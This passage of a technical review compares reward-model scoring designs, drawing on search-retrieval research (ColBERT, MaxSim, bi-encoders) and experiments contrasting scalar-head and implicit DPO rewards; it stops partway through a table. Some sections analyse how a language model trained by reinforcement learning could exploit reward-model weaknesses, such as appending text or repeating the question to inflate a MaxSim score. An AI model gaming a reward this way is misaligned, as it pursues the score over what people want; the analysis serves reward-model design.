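Proofs of what a scoring rule can represent also don't always explain differences in benchmark accuracy. On RewardBench, the two-billion-parameter General Preference Model with two-dimensional vectors scored 80.3% and the Bradley-Terry model 74.9%. Each RewardBench item is a single pair of responses, so it can't contain a cycle, and a scalar score could in principle get every item right. The ability to represent cycles therefore doesn't explain the gain. The two models also differed in how their scores were scaled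 and in the prompt-dependent weights, and either difference could have changed what the network learned.

Theorems about the best possible fit assume that training reaches the minimum of the loss. Consistency results, such as one for softmax-weighted pooling, also assume unlimited data. Real training starts from a particular language model, changes its weights in small steps along the gradient and then stops. When many functions fit the data, these steps determine which one training reaches. A few proofs follow the training updates, including one that compares scalar-head and implicit reward models.

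Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of two features, accuracy and length, and in every training pair the chosen response is ahead by 1 on accuracy and by 10 on length. If both weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss changes them in proportion to these differences, for example to 0.01 for accuracy and 0.1 for length. Length then contributes 1.0 to the score gap in each pair, while accuracy contributes 0.01. Later steps keep the weights in the same proportion. The model ranks every training pair correctly, but it gives a lower score to a response that is ahead of another by 1 on accuracy and behind it by 1 on length.

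Measuring length in units a hundred times larger reduces the difference in each pair to 0.1. The data, the loss and the functions the model can represent stay the same. But the same first step now gives weights of 0.01 to accuracy and 0.001 to length, so accuracy accounts for 99% of the score gap and the accurate response scores higher. A scoring design can change a feature's scale in the same way. For example, summing token scores magnifies differences in length, while averaging them does not.

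## What comparisons of search systems show about late interaction

Search engines and reward models both turn a pair of texts into a number. Search researchers have compared late interaction with its alternatives for years, sometimes using the same base model and training data for both. No such comparison appears to exist for reward models, so most of the evidence on MaxSim comes from search.

The simplest of these alternatives is the bi-encoder, which search researchers also call a dense model. It turns each text into a single vector and scores the pair by how similar the two vectors are. Late interaction instead keeps a vector for every token, and a cross-encoder reads the two texts together. Xu, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval*, describe large search systems in which a fast model picks a few hundred or thousand candidates from the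 whole collection and a slower, more accurate one, such as a cross-encoder, ranks them.

### ColBERT step by step

ColBERT starts from BERT, an older language model in which every token can attend to the tokens on both sides of it. ColBERT adds a marker at the start of each text to show whether it is a query or a document, and pads short queries to 32 tokens with blanks. BERT learned to fill in blanks in its original training, so the padding gives the model extra query vectors that can stand for related terms. A linear layer then shrinks each token's vector to 128 numbers, and ColBERT scales the result to length one and drops the document's punctuation. MaxSim has no weights, so training changes only BERT, the markers and the linear layer.

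Each training example contains a query, a relevant passage and an irrelevant one. Khattab and Zaharia use a softmax loss over the two scores, which for two items is the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$-\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+e^{s^-}} = -\log\sigma(s^+ - s^-)$$

ColBERT therefore learns from comparisons in the same way as a standard reward model, except that the comparisons are about relevance.

The main test used MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with real queries from Microsoft's Bing. Its usual measure, MRR@10, gives a query 1 point if the highest-ranked relevant passage is in first place, 1/2 if it is in second, and so on down to 1/10 for tenth, then averages over queries. On a scale of 0 to 100, ColBERT scored 34.9. A cross-encoder with the same version of BERT and the same loss scored 36.0, so late interaction was faster but scored about one point lower.

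To find out which parts of ColBERT mattered, Khattab and Zaharia trained variants that used five of BERT's twelve layers. One gave each text a single vector of 4,096 numbers, the same total as 32 query vectors of 128 numbers each. Another replaced the maximum similarity with the average. Both ranked passages worse than a five-layer ColBERT. In the full model, cutting each token's vector to 24 numbers and storing them at lower precision lowered the score by only one point. Giving each token its own vector seems to matter more than how much detail each vector holds.

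Search research offers less evidence about scoring competing documents together. Khattab and Zaharia cite duoBERT, which reads a query with two documents and judges which is more relevant. It gained 1% in MRR@10 over a BERT that reads one document at a time, but required at least 1.4 times as much computation.

### Late interaction against single vectors

Sourty, Chaffin and colleagues (2026) come closest to a controlled comparison in *DenseOn with the LateOn*. They trained a bi-encoder and a late-interaction model on the same English data, from the same 149-million-parameter base model, and then a larger pair in nine languages. The models in each pair still differ in a few details, such as the prefixes and the training for shortened vectors that only the bi-encoders received. The scores below are nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents come near the top of the first ten results.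 A perfect ranking scores 100.

| Test | Bi-encoder | Late interaction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEIR, 15 English search tasks | 56.20 | 57.22 | 1.02 |
| BEIR without overlap with the training data | 58.81 | 61.36 | 2.55 |
| Code search | 71.53 | 73.48 | 1.95 |
| MIRACL, the 5 languages trained on | 59.61 | 65.61 | 6.00 |
| MIRACL, all 18 languages | 58.02 | 67.04 | 9.02 |
| Long documents, the languages trained on | 64.98 | 87.69 | 22.71 |
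| Long documents, all languages | 51.59 | 77.92 | 26.33 |

Sourty and colleagues conclude that late interaction generalises better beyond its training data, and the language results support this well. With the five trained languages removed from the MIRACL average, the bi-encoder scores about 57.4 and late interaction about 67.6 on the other 13. The gap is about ten points on those languages, compared with six on the trained ones.

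The English results are weaker support. Late interaction leads by an average of 2.6 points on the five BEIR tasks whose training sets both models learned from, but by only 0.3 on the other ten. Removing overlapping test items widens the gap, mostly because of ArguAna, a task in which the system is given a whole argument as the query and must find a counterargument. The bi-encoder's score on ArguAna fell from 54.7 to 40.0, although only 1.5% of that collection was removed. On the other 13 tasks, the gap grew only from about 1.5 to 1.8 points.

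ArguAna is also where single vectors can do best. Abdallah, Ali and Jatowt (2026), in *UIBK-Embedding*, trained one model to produce both kinds of output. On a small version of ArguAna, its single vector scored 67.4 and its token matching 51.7, while on NFCorpus, a set of medical queries, the single vector scored 34.3 and token matching 40.4. They say that a single vector is better when a long query has to match as a whole, and token matching is better when one name or phrase determines the match. That is plausible, but their token matching uses only the first 64 tokens of a query and their single vector uses up to 256, which could account for some of the difference on ArguAna. On the full NFCorpus, Sourty and colleagues' bi-encoder beat their late-interaction model, so the design alone doesn't determine which model does better on a given task.

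The size of the advantage varies a great deal with training. Lac and Wu (2026), in *NeoMME*, also put both outputs on one base model. On BEIR, late interaction scored 48.8 against 30.6 for the single vector with 260 million parameters, and 51.3 against 36.9 with 800 million. Those gaps are 18.2 and 14.4 points, compared with one point between Sourty and colleagues' English models. Lac and Wu trained on about 430,000 text queries, whereas Sourty and colleagues trained their multilingual models on hundreds of millions of pairs. A single vector may need more training to catch up, but the two studies also used different base models and training methods.

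One experiment did change only the pooling. *Training-Free Lexical-Dense Fusion for Conversational-Memory Retrieval* (2026) searched long chat histories using one stored vector per turn. Scoring a conversation by its best-matching turn instead of the average of its turns ranked the right conversation first 13.5 to 23.7 percentage points more often, across all six encoders. Nothing was retrained, so training can't explain the gain. But the vectors stood for turns rather than tokens, and averaging a long conversation is bound to dilute the one turn that holds the answer.

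Single vectors also fall short for a mathematical reason. Suppose the query and each document were represented by one number each, and a document's score were its number multiplied by the query's. With documents at 1, 2 and 3, any positive query ranks 3 first and any negative query ranks 1 first, so no query can put document 2 first. Longer vectors can avoid this problem, but for any fixed length there are sets of results that no query can bring to the top by a given margin. LIMIT, a 2025 benchmark, tests for this weakness. Abdallah and colleagues report that, on the small version, their combined model found 91.4% of the relevant documents in its first two results, compared with 83.5% for an earlier late-interaction model and about 54% for the best single-vector model, despite its eight billion parameters. Lac and Wu caution that such artificial tests don't show that late interaction is better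 on every task.

A standard reward model largely avoids this problem because it is a cross-encoder, so its hidden state has to be useful only for the prompt it has just read, not for every possible query. Cross-encoders are accurate enough that both Sourty and colleagues and Abdallah and colleagues train their late-interaction models to imitate a cross-encoder's scores.

### What MaxSim responds to

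A MaxSim score is easy to trace back to the words that produced it. In *An Analysis on Matching Mechanisms and Token Pruning for Late-interaction Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) traced ColBERT's scores for queries and relevant passages from MS MARCO. Document tokens that also appear in the query contributed 69.1% of the score, and words other than common ones such as "the" and "of" contributed 74.3%. The first tenth of a passage contributed 34.3% and the last tenth 2.4%. ColBERT behaves much like older search methods that count shared words and give extra weight to rare ones, even though it can match any token with any other.

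These shares don't prove that exact words determine the ranking. Relevant passages tend to repeat words from the query, and irrelevant candidates may repeat them just as often. Liu and colleagues also give no comparable breakdown for bi-encoders or cross-encoders, so their figures can't show that ColBERT relies on exact words more than those designs do.

None of these comparisons isolates paraphrase, word order or negation, but the formula implies that any sensitivity to them must come from the token vectors. If each token's vector depended on the word alone, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would get the same score for every query. Any difference has to come from the encoder, which adjusts each vector to its context. Negation can depend on this adjustment too, because MaxSim may never select the vector for "not". In that case, the negation affects the score only if it changes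 the vectors of the words around it.

MaxSim also ignores every match except the best one, which could discard useful information. *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics* tested this on 201 queries where a late-interaction model failed to rank the relevant document in the top ten. If ignoring those matches caused the failures, the relevant documents should have had stronger ignored matches than the documents ranked above them. They did on ArguAna, which had only 15 queries, but there was no clear pattern overall.

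### Why added text cannot lower the score

In most current language models each token attends only to earlier tokens, and search researchers call such an encoder causal. Adding a token to the end of a document then leaves all the earlier document vectors unchanged. For query token $i$, with vector $a_i$, and a document with vectors $b_1,\dots,b_k$, the new best match is

$$\max_{j\le k+1} a_i^\top b_j = \max\Big(\max_{j\le k} a_i^\top b_j,\; a_i^\top b_{k+1}\Big) \ge \max_{j\le k} a_i^\top b_j$$

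Adding a token to a document can't lower its score, because the score sums only the best match for each query token. Suppose a query has two tokens whose best matches are 0.6 and 0.5, for a score of 1.1. If the added token's similarities to them are 0.3 and 0.7, the second match improves and the score rises to 1.3. If its similarities are 0.2 and 0.1, the score stays at 1.1.

The rule applies only when a text is compared with longer versions of itself, so an unrelated longer document may still score lower. The gain is also limited, because no similarity can exceed 1 and so a two-token query cannot score above 2.

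A bidirectional encoder such as BERT gives no such guarantee. Its earlier tokens can attend to the added text, so their vectors change and their matches may get worse. A bi-encoder also avoids the problem, because adding text changes its single vector and can move it away from the query.

*Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics* tested the prediction on NanoBEIR, a reduced version of BEIR. Its 13 datasets, merged into one collection, gave 56,718 chunks of text and 649 queries. The test compared four models:

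| Model | Vectors per text | Encoder | Parameters | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jina-embeddings-v4 | One per token | Causal | 4 billion | Longer chunks did more harm across nearly the whole range |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | One | Causal | 4 billion | None of significance |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | One per token | Bidirectional | 0.15 billion | Only among very short and very long chunks |
| ColBERT-Zero | One per token | Bidirectional | 0.15 billion | Only among very short and very long chunks |

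The last column comes from comparing how much adding a chunk of a given length to the collection lowers nDCG@10 with how much it would if length made no difference. With the bidirectional models, very short chunks lowered the score less than chance would predict, and exceptionally long ones lowered it more. The irrelevant chunks that the causal late-interaction model retrieved were also much longer than the relevant ones, while those that the causal single-vector model retrieved were close to the relevant ones in length.

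This fits the derivation, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The two causal models differ in their base models and training data as well as in their pooling, and the bidirectional models are about 27 times smaller. A cleaner test would train one base model with each kind of output, then lengthen the same documents by set amounts. The paper suggests a controlled length test for future work. The inequality holds regardless, but it's uncertain how much of the observed bias it causes, since a trained encoder could give most added tokens vectors that match nothing.

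### What this would mean for a reward model

If a developer put a plain MaxSim head on a causal language model and matched each prompt token with its best counterpart in the response, adding text to the end of a response could never lower its score. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. For example, a response to the wine-stain question might say to rinse the shirt in cold water. Adding "then dry it on high heat", which would set the stain, couldn't lower the score, and neither could adding an insult to the user or an admission that everything before it was wrong.

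Training on more comparisons wouldn't fix this. If labelers prefer the original response to the longer version, the score gap $r_c - r_r$ can never be positive. The model therefore can't give their choice a probability above 0.5, and the Bradley-Terry loss on that pair can't fall below 0.693. A scalar head doesn't have this limit, because its last hidden state can reflect the insult.

Such a head would reward responses for covering the prompt. Once every prompt token had a near-perfect match, extra text would neither raise nor lower the score, and a response might easily reach that point by repeating the question. Ordinary test data might not reveal the problem, because one response in a pair is rarely the other with text added.

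The guarantee depends on details of the design, and some changes to the head would break it while others would not:

| Change to the MaxSim head | Can added text lower the score? |
|---|---|
| Divide by the number of prompt tokens | No |
| Give each prompt token a positive learned weight | No |
| Use a bidirectional encoder | Yes |
| Match each response token to the prompt and take the average | Yes |
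| Add the output of a scalar head | Yes |
| Subtract matches to learned vectors that stand for faults | Yes |

Search researchers already use the first two changes. Sourty and colleagues divide by the query's length in training, and *SmallReason-ColBERT* adds a layer that learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each query token. That layer has only 129 parameters and raised the model's average on BRIGHT, a benchmark of queries that need reasoning, from 19.6 to 21.4. Both changes affect only the query's side of the score, so neither penalises anything in the document. Adding text could still lower the score slightly if the response ends with an end-of-text token that takes part in the matching, because the added text moves that token and changes its vector.

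Nobody appears to have published a late-interaction head trained on human preference comparisons, so we have no direct evidence of how one would behave. Even *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025), which tries to make reward models more robust, starts from the usual scalar head.

### Token matching with a reference answer

The nearest thing in use is BERTScore, an older measure of how closely a generated text matches a reference text. It compares token vectors in both directions. With $a_1,\dots,a_m$ for the reference and $b_1,\dots,b_k$ for the response,

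$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j a_i^\top b_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_i a_i^\top b_j, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$R$ is MaxSim divided by the length of the reference, and measures how much of the reference the response covers. $P$ measures how much of the response the reference supports, so irrelevant additions lower it. If a two-token response matches a two-token reference with similarities of 0.9, $R$, $P$ and $F_1$ are all 0.9. If the response then gains two tokens whose best matches are only 0.1, and the other vectors stay the same, $R$ remains 0.9, but $P$ drops to 0.5 and $F_1$ to 0.64.

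*Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses $F_1$ as a reward. The model watches a film clip and writes a character's next line, and BERTScore compares that line with the reference. Three other rewards cover the output's format, its description of the scene, and whether its reasoning makes the reference line more likely. After reinforcement learning on all four, the model averaged 73.1 on three qualities that another language model graded, compared with 69.8 after supervised fine-tuning alone. This result comes from one training run that combined all four rewards, so it doesn't show what BERTScore contributed.

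BERTScore needs a reference answer for every prompt, and in this use its encoder never learns from human comparisons. It scores each answer by its similarity to that one reference, so a different answer that people liked better could score lower, and a false answer in nearly the same words could score well.

### Relevance and preference

Even a perfect measure of relevance would miss much of what people want from a response. A passage is relevant if it is about what the searcher asked, but a preference between responses may depend on accuracy, tone, length, or whether the model should have answered at all. Both answers to the wine-stain question mention the wine and the shirt, so matching those words does little to distinguish the rinsing instructions from the advice to see a dry cleaner. MS MARCO labels one or a few passages per query as relevant and doesn't explicitly label any as irrelevant,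 whereas preference data usually compares two responses that are both on topic.

Some search tasks are closer to judging preferences. OBLIQ-Bench contains queries about stance, intent and irony, where shared words and topics do little to identify the right document. Two late-interaction models, SmallReason-ColBERT and Sourty and colleagues' English model, scored 3.7 and 6.1 out of 100 on it, while two single-vector models scored 4.6 and 4.7. All four did badly, and late interaction had no consistent advantage.

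Search systems and reward models also score texts that are produced differently. Most documents in a search collection existed before the query and before the model that scores them. In reinforcement learning, a language model is trained to write responses that score higher, so a scoring weakness that would move a document a few places in search rankings could lead the language model to exploit that weakness regularly.

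## Experiments that read the reward from a hidden state or from token probabilities

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, ran a controlled test of the scoring rule on preference data, whereas comparisons of search systems train on relevance labels. They trained pairs of reward models from the same language model, on the same comparisons and with the same Bradley-Terry loss, and changed only how the model computes its score. One model in each pair had a scalar head, and the other was an implicit reward model, which computes its score from the probabilities of the response's tokens. The model with the scalar head was much better at recognising good responses that were worded in unfamiliar ways, but the implicit model was often better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

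### Two rewards from one language model

The explicit reward is the usual scalar-head score without its constant term, $r_{\text{EX}}(x,y) = u^\top h_{x,y}$, where $u$ is the head's weight vector and $h_{x,y}$ is the last hidden state.

The implicit reward comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the usual goal of RLHF, which is a high reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For any reward $r$, the language model that best meets this goal is

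$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus $\beta\log Z(x)$. The second term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss. That leaves

$$r_{\text{IM}}(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_{k=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

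The second step holds because a language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Suppose the reference model gives the four tokens of "Rinse in cold water" probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, and training changes them to 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.72. The log ratios are 0.69, 0, 0.41 and −0.11, which add up to 0.99. With $\beta = 0.01$, the main setting in these experiments, the reward is 0.0099.

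The implicit reward is therefore a kind of token-level scoring that pools by summing. It is more constrained than a head that can give each token any number, because a token's score depends on its probability, and the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one. Raising one token's probability therefore lowers the probability of others. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) treats these token terms as a proxy for a trained reward model's score, which is safe only if the two kinds of reward generalise alike.

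### How one comparison changes the score of a new response

To see where the two rewards might diverge, Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a comparison changes the score of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. They assumed that the hidden states stay fixed, so that training changes only the scalar head or, in the implicit model, the output layer that turns hidden states into token probabilities. For the scalar head the change is

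$$\Delta r_{\text{EX}}(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\; h_{\bar x,\bar y}^\top\big(h_{x,y_c} - h_{x,y_r}\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is one minus the predicted probability of the labeler's choice. The new response gains if its hidden state is more similar to that of the chosen response than to that of the rejected one. Its words matter only through the hidden state.

For the implicit model, the change compares every token of the new response with every token of the two training responses:

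$$\Delta r_{\text{IM}}(\bar x,\bar y) \approx \eta\, g\,\beta^2\Big[\sum_{k,l}\rho_{k,l}(y_c)\, h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}}^\top h_{x,y_{c,<l}} - \sum_{k,l}\rho_{k,l}(y_r)\, h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}}^\top h_{x,y_{r,<l}}\Big]$$

Similar hidden states still matter, but each similarity now has a coefficient that can be negative. For a training response $v$,

$$\rho_{k,l}(v) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = v_l] - \pi(\bar y_k\mid x,v_{<l}) - \pi(v_l\mid \bar x,\bar y_{<k}) + \sum_w \pi(w\mid \bar x,\bar y_{<k})\,\pi(w\mid x,v_{<l})$$

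The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The next two terms subtract the probability of each token appearing in the other's place, and the last measures how much the two sets of predictions overlap. If the tokens match, the coefficient is positive. If they differ, it can be negative, most likely when each token would fit well in the other's place, as synonyms would. Learning that one wording is good can therefore lower the score of another wording with the same meaning.

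Take a prompt that asks for agreement, with "yes" as the chosen response and "no" as the rejected one. Let the implicit model's probabilities be 0.4 for "yes", 0.2 for "no", 0.2 for "sure", 0.1 for "never" and 0.1 for one other word. For the scalar head, let the hidden states be (1, 0) after "yes", (0, 1) after "no", (0.8, 0.3) after "sure" and (0.2, 0.9) after "never". Leaving out the factors that all four responses share, one training step changes the scores as follows:

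| Response | Change with a scalar head | Change with an implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" (chosen) | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| "no" (rejected) | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| "sure" (not in the comparison) | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| "never" (not in the comparison) | −0.7 | −0.2 |

Both designs widen the gap between "yes" and "no" by 2.0. The scalar head also moves "sure" above "never", because the hidden state after "sure" resembles the one after "yes". The implicit model lowers "sure" and "never" by the same amount, so it doesn't learn which is better.

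### A theorem about unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues proved that this pattern holds when the hidden states stay fixed, both designs can fit all the training comparisons, and training uses gradient descent with a small enough learning rate. They also assume that every training and test response is a single token, and that no test response appears among the training responses.

Under these conditions, both models reach perfect training accuracy. But the implicit model scores exactly 50% on the test data throughout training, because it gives both responses in each pair the same reward. This happens because the output layer has a separate row of weights for each token, and training never changes the rows for tokens outside the training responses. The scalar head eventually ranks correctly at least the test pairs that a max-margin separator does. This separator is the direction that divides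 the chosen from the rejected hidden states in the training data with the widest gap.

The theorem does not apply to a scalar head whose hidden states group responses by something other than meaning. It also covers only single-token responses, which is a severe restriction because a paraphrase of a long response normally reuses many familiar tokens. If the hidden states can change as well, the update formulas gain extra terms that depend on the network's architecture, so whether the effect persists in ordinary training can only be determined by experiment.

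*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) drops the assumption that the implicit model can fit the data. In its example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, but the model has one parameter and can express only rewards close to $(\alpha, -\alpha, 0)$. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, the best fit has a positive $\alpha$, and the second response ranks last despite having the highest true reward. A scalar head restricted to the same set of rewards would produce the same wrong ranking, so this failure comes from limited capacity and an uneven choice of pairs.

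### Agreement, disagreement and their paraphrases

The first experiment on wording used prompts that ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agree, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: never", then labeled the first group as chosen and the second as rejected. They trained four base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 80 prompts and tested them on 40 others, using three random seeds. Unlike in the theory, they trained all the weights.

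Both designs ranked the original responses perfectly. The scalar heads still ranked every pair correctly when the responses were replaced with paraphrases such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope", but the implicit models were right 2.2% of the time on the training prompts and 1.9% on the new ones. Higher and lower learning rates gave similar results, as did values of $\beta$ from 0.005 to 0.1.

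Before any reward training, the language models' hidden states already contained the information the scalar head uses. The researchers computed the max-margin separator from these states, and it correctly ranked all the paraphrased pairs for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for the others.

An accuracy of 2% is far below the theorem's 50%, so the implicit models must have systematically preferred disagreement. The update formula allows this, but the wording of the test may have made the reversal more extreme. The test used only two paraphrases of agreement and two of disagreement. Both paraphrases of agreement begin with "My", as do two of the four original rejected responses and none of the chosen ones. An implicit model that had learned to make "My" less likely as an opening word would give agreement a lower score for that reason alone. It would still be relying on tokens,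 but other paraphrases might have produced an accuracy closer to 50%.

### Preferences about chat and mathematics

In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues used six instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, again with three seeds. They trained one set of reward models on 2,000 chat comparisons from UltraFeedback and another on 1,000 comparisons of mathematical solutions from RewardMATH. The two scoring designs reached nearly the same training loss and accuracy, so neither had learned the training data much better than the other.

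For the chat models, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite both responses in each test pair with as little of the original wording as possible, or translate them into French or Spanish. They checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and accepted 39. For the mathematics models, they counted RewardBench's mathematics pairs as a change of wording. To change the domain, they tested the chat models on mathematics and code, and the mathematics models on chat and code.

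The margin in the table is the absolute difference between the scores of the two responses, divided by the standard deviation of all scores on that test set.

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy, scalar head | Accuracy, implicit | Margin, scalar head | Margin, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% | 1.014 | 0.813 |
| Chat | New wording or language | 66.5% | 60.2% | 0.976 | 0.763 |
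| Chat | New domain | 62.1% | 72.0% | 0.807 | 0.726 |
| Mathematics | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% | 1.602 | 1.377 |
| Mathematics | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% | 1.667 | 1.035 |
| Mathematics | New domain | 50.5% | 51.7% | 0.755 | 0.604 |

Scalar heads had the larger average margin in every row, which earlier proofs link to easier reinforcement learning.

After training on chat, the scalar head was more accurate in all 18 combinations of base model and seed, both on the original test set and on its paraphrases. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by almost the same amount for both designs, 6.5 percentage points for the scalar head and 6.7 for the implicit model, and translation lowered the scalar head's accuracy more than the implicit model's. The theory might lead one to expect the scalar head's advantage to grow when the wording changes. Razin and colleagues reply that an ordinary test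 set already expresses familiar content in new words. That is plausible, but it makes sensitivity to wording hard to distinguish from generally lower accuracy.

The difference between the two designs is clearer in the mathematics models. Both designs were equally accurate on RewardMATH, but on the RewardBench pairs the implicit model's accuracy fell to about chance while the scalar head's stayed near 99%. However, the RewardBench pairs come from a different dataset and may differ from the training data in more than wording.

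The implicit model often did better than the scalar head when tested outside its training domain. After training on chat, it ranked 73.7% of RewardBench's mathematics pairs correctly, compared with 51.3% for the scalar head, and 83.0% of the code pairs, compared with 75.4%. Both scored about 59% on RewardMATH. After training on mathematics, the implicit model again did better on code, with 74.0% against 60.4%. The scalar head did slightly better on chat, but both scored below 50%.

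The strangest result was on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which the implicit model ranked more accurately after training on chat (73.7%) than after training on mathematics (51.5%). The scalar head did better after training on mathematics. Nobody has explained this, and Razin and colleagues leave open when implicit models have a real advantage. Each test set had only 200 pairs, so each accuracy has a sampling error of about three percentage points, but the largest differences are far bigger.

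The experiments also used little training data, with prompts and responses of at most 512 tokens. Training a larger model on more comparisons would expose it to more ways of saying the same thing, which might narrow the gap. And a developer cannot tell from accuracy on fixed pairs how a reward model will behave when a language model is trained to maximise its score.

### Which difference between the designs matters

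A scalar head reads only the last hidden state, while an implicit reward depends on the hidden states throughout the response. Perhaps the earlier states mislead it, since they cannot reflect how the response ends. Razin and colleagues tested this by applying a linear head to the average of all the response's hidden states. Because the head is linear,

$$u^\top\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t\Big) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u^\top h_t$$

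so this model is also a token-level scorer that takes the mean of its token scores. It showed the same pattern as the usual scalar head. Combining scores from many tokens therefore doesn't by itself cause the weakness. The test covered one eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on chat, and the researchers did not try token heads with a sum, a maximum or a minimum, or heads trained on labels for separate steps.

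Removing the reference model from the implicit reward, so that the score was just the log probability of the response, also left the pattern unchanged.

A further comparison used a generative reward model, which is given the prompt and response and asked whether the answer is correct. Its probability for the token "Yes" is the score. After training on chat, it reached 71.4% on the ordinary test set, 66.6% under new wording and 61.6% in new domains, close to the scalar head's results in each case. After training on mathematics, it ranked 91.8% of the RewardBench mathematics pairs correctly, against 51.5% for the implicit model. A token probability can evidently give a robust score if the token is a fixed verdict on the response rather than part of the response. This comparison is less controlled than the main one because the generative model was trained with a different loss, to answer "Yes"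 for chosen responses and "No" for rejected ones.

### Whether an implicit model must learn to write good answers

Before this work, some researchers explained the weakness of implicit rewards differently. An implicit reward model also generates text, and a higher score for a response means a higher probability of generating it. In many tasks, a correct answer is easier to check than to produce. The implicit model might therefore do worse because it has to learn to produce correct answers, while a scalar head only has to learn to check them.

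Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while its total probability of writing a correct response grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. For example, if the reference model writes a correct answer once in a million attempts and $\delta$ equals $\beta$, the trained model can rank perfectly and still write a correct one fewer than three times in a million.

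The argument works best for small margins. If a margin of $\delta$ holds between every possible correct response and every possible incorrect one, the same definitions imply that the odds of writing a correct response must grow by a factor of at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.01$, a margin of 0.2 would turn odds of one in a million into odds of about 485 to 1, so the model would have to be a good generator. But training compares only some responses, so a model can widen the gap between a correct and an incorrect response while both become less likely than other text.

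The researchers tested the claim on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check, but finding one in a large network is believed to be hard. Each prompt described a network of ten points with at least one such route. Both responses listed the points in some order, but only the chosen response formed a valid route. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples and measured accuracy on 200 more. The implicit model scored 99.3% and the scalar head 98.0%.

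They then had the implicit model write one route for each training and test network, and none of the routes were valid. The model had learned to tell good routes from bad ones without learning to write them, so the need to generate can't be a general reason for poor ranking. This was only one artificial task, though, and the need to generate may still matter in others.

### Evidence from other comparisons

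Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had already measured a gap between the two designs. They trained both on one of three preference datasets, using base models of two and seven billion parameters, and tested them on the other datasets as well. On data like the training data, the designs were about equal, with the scalar head winning 52% of the comparisons. On other datasets, it won more than 90%, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. The designs also differed in learning rate and number of passes through the data, so the gap may not come from the scoring rule alone.

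Lin and colleagues' results partly conflict with the later ones. When they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, the scalar head did better despite the change of subject. That test kept the same task, whereas Razin and colleagues moved from chat to mathematics and code. The advantage of implicit models may therefore depend on the change of task, but no experiment has yet varied the subject and the task separately.

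Benchmarks of finished models show the same pattern but control for far fewer differences between the models. *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, reports an average accuracy of 55.4% for the implicit reward of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO. An explicit reward model of the same size and family scored 68.0%, but the two were trained on different data.

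### Training the implicit reward on every prefix

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, accept that implicit rewards can rely on superficial cues, but they blame the way developers train them. The usual loss leaves the token rewards undetermined, yet developers use them to judge partial responses. Their alternative trains the average log ratio of every prefix, meaning the first $t$ tokens of a response:

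$$\bar v_t = \frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

Training pushes this value above a fixed margin if the response ends in a correct answer, and below the negative of that margin if it doesn't. The label on a prefix depends only on whether this particular continuation succeeded, so a prefix from a failed solution may contain no mistake.

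Gao and colleagues compared their model with a DPO reward and an explicit reward model called Q-RM on math problems. The best-of-n test measured how well each could pick a correct solution from responses by the same language model that wrote the training data. ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate errors in step-by-step solutions, used a different format from the training data. Its results are F1 scores, which are higher when a model misses fewer errors and raises fewer false alarms.

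| Base model | Best-of-n: Q-RM | Best-of-n: DPO reward | Best-of-n: prefix training | ProcessBench: Q-RM | ProcessBench: DPO reward | ProcessBench: prefix training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
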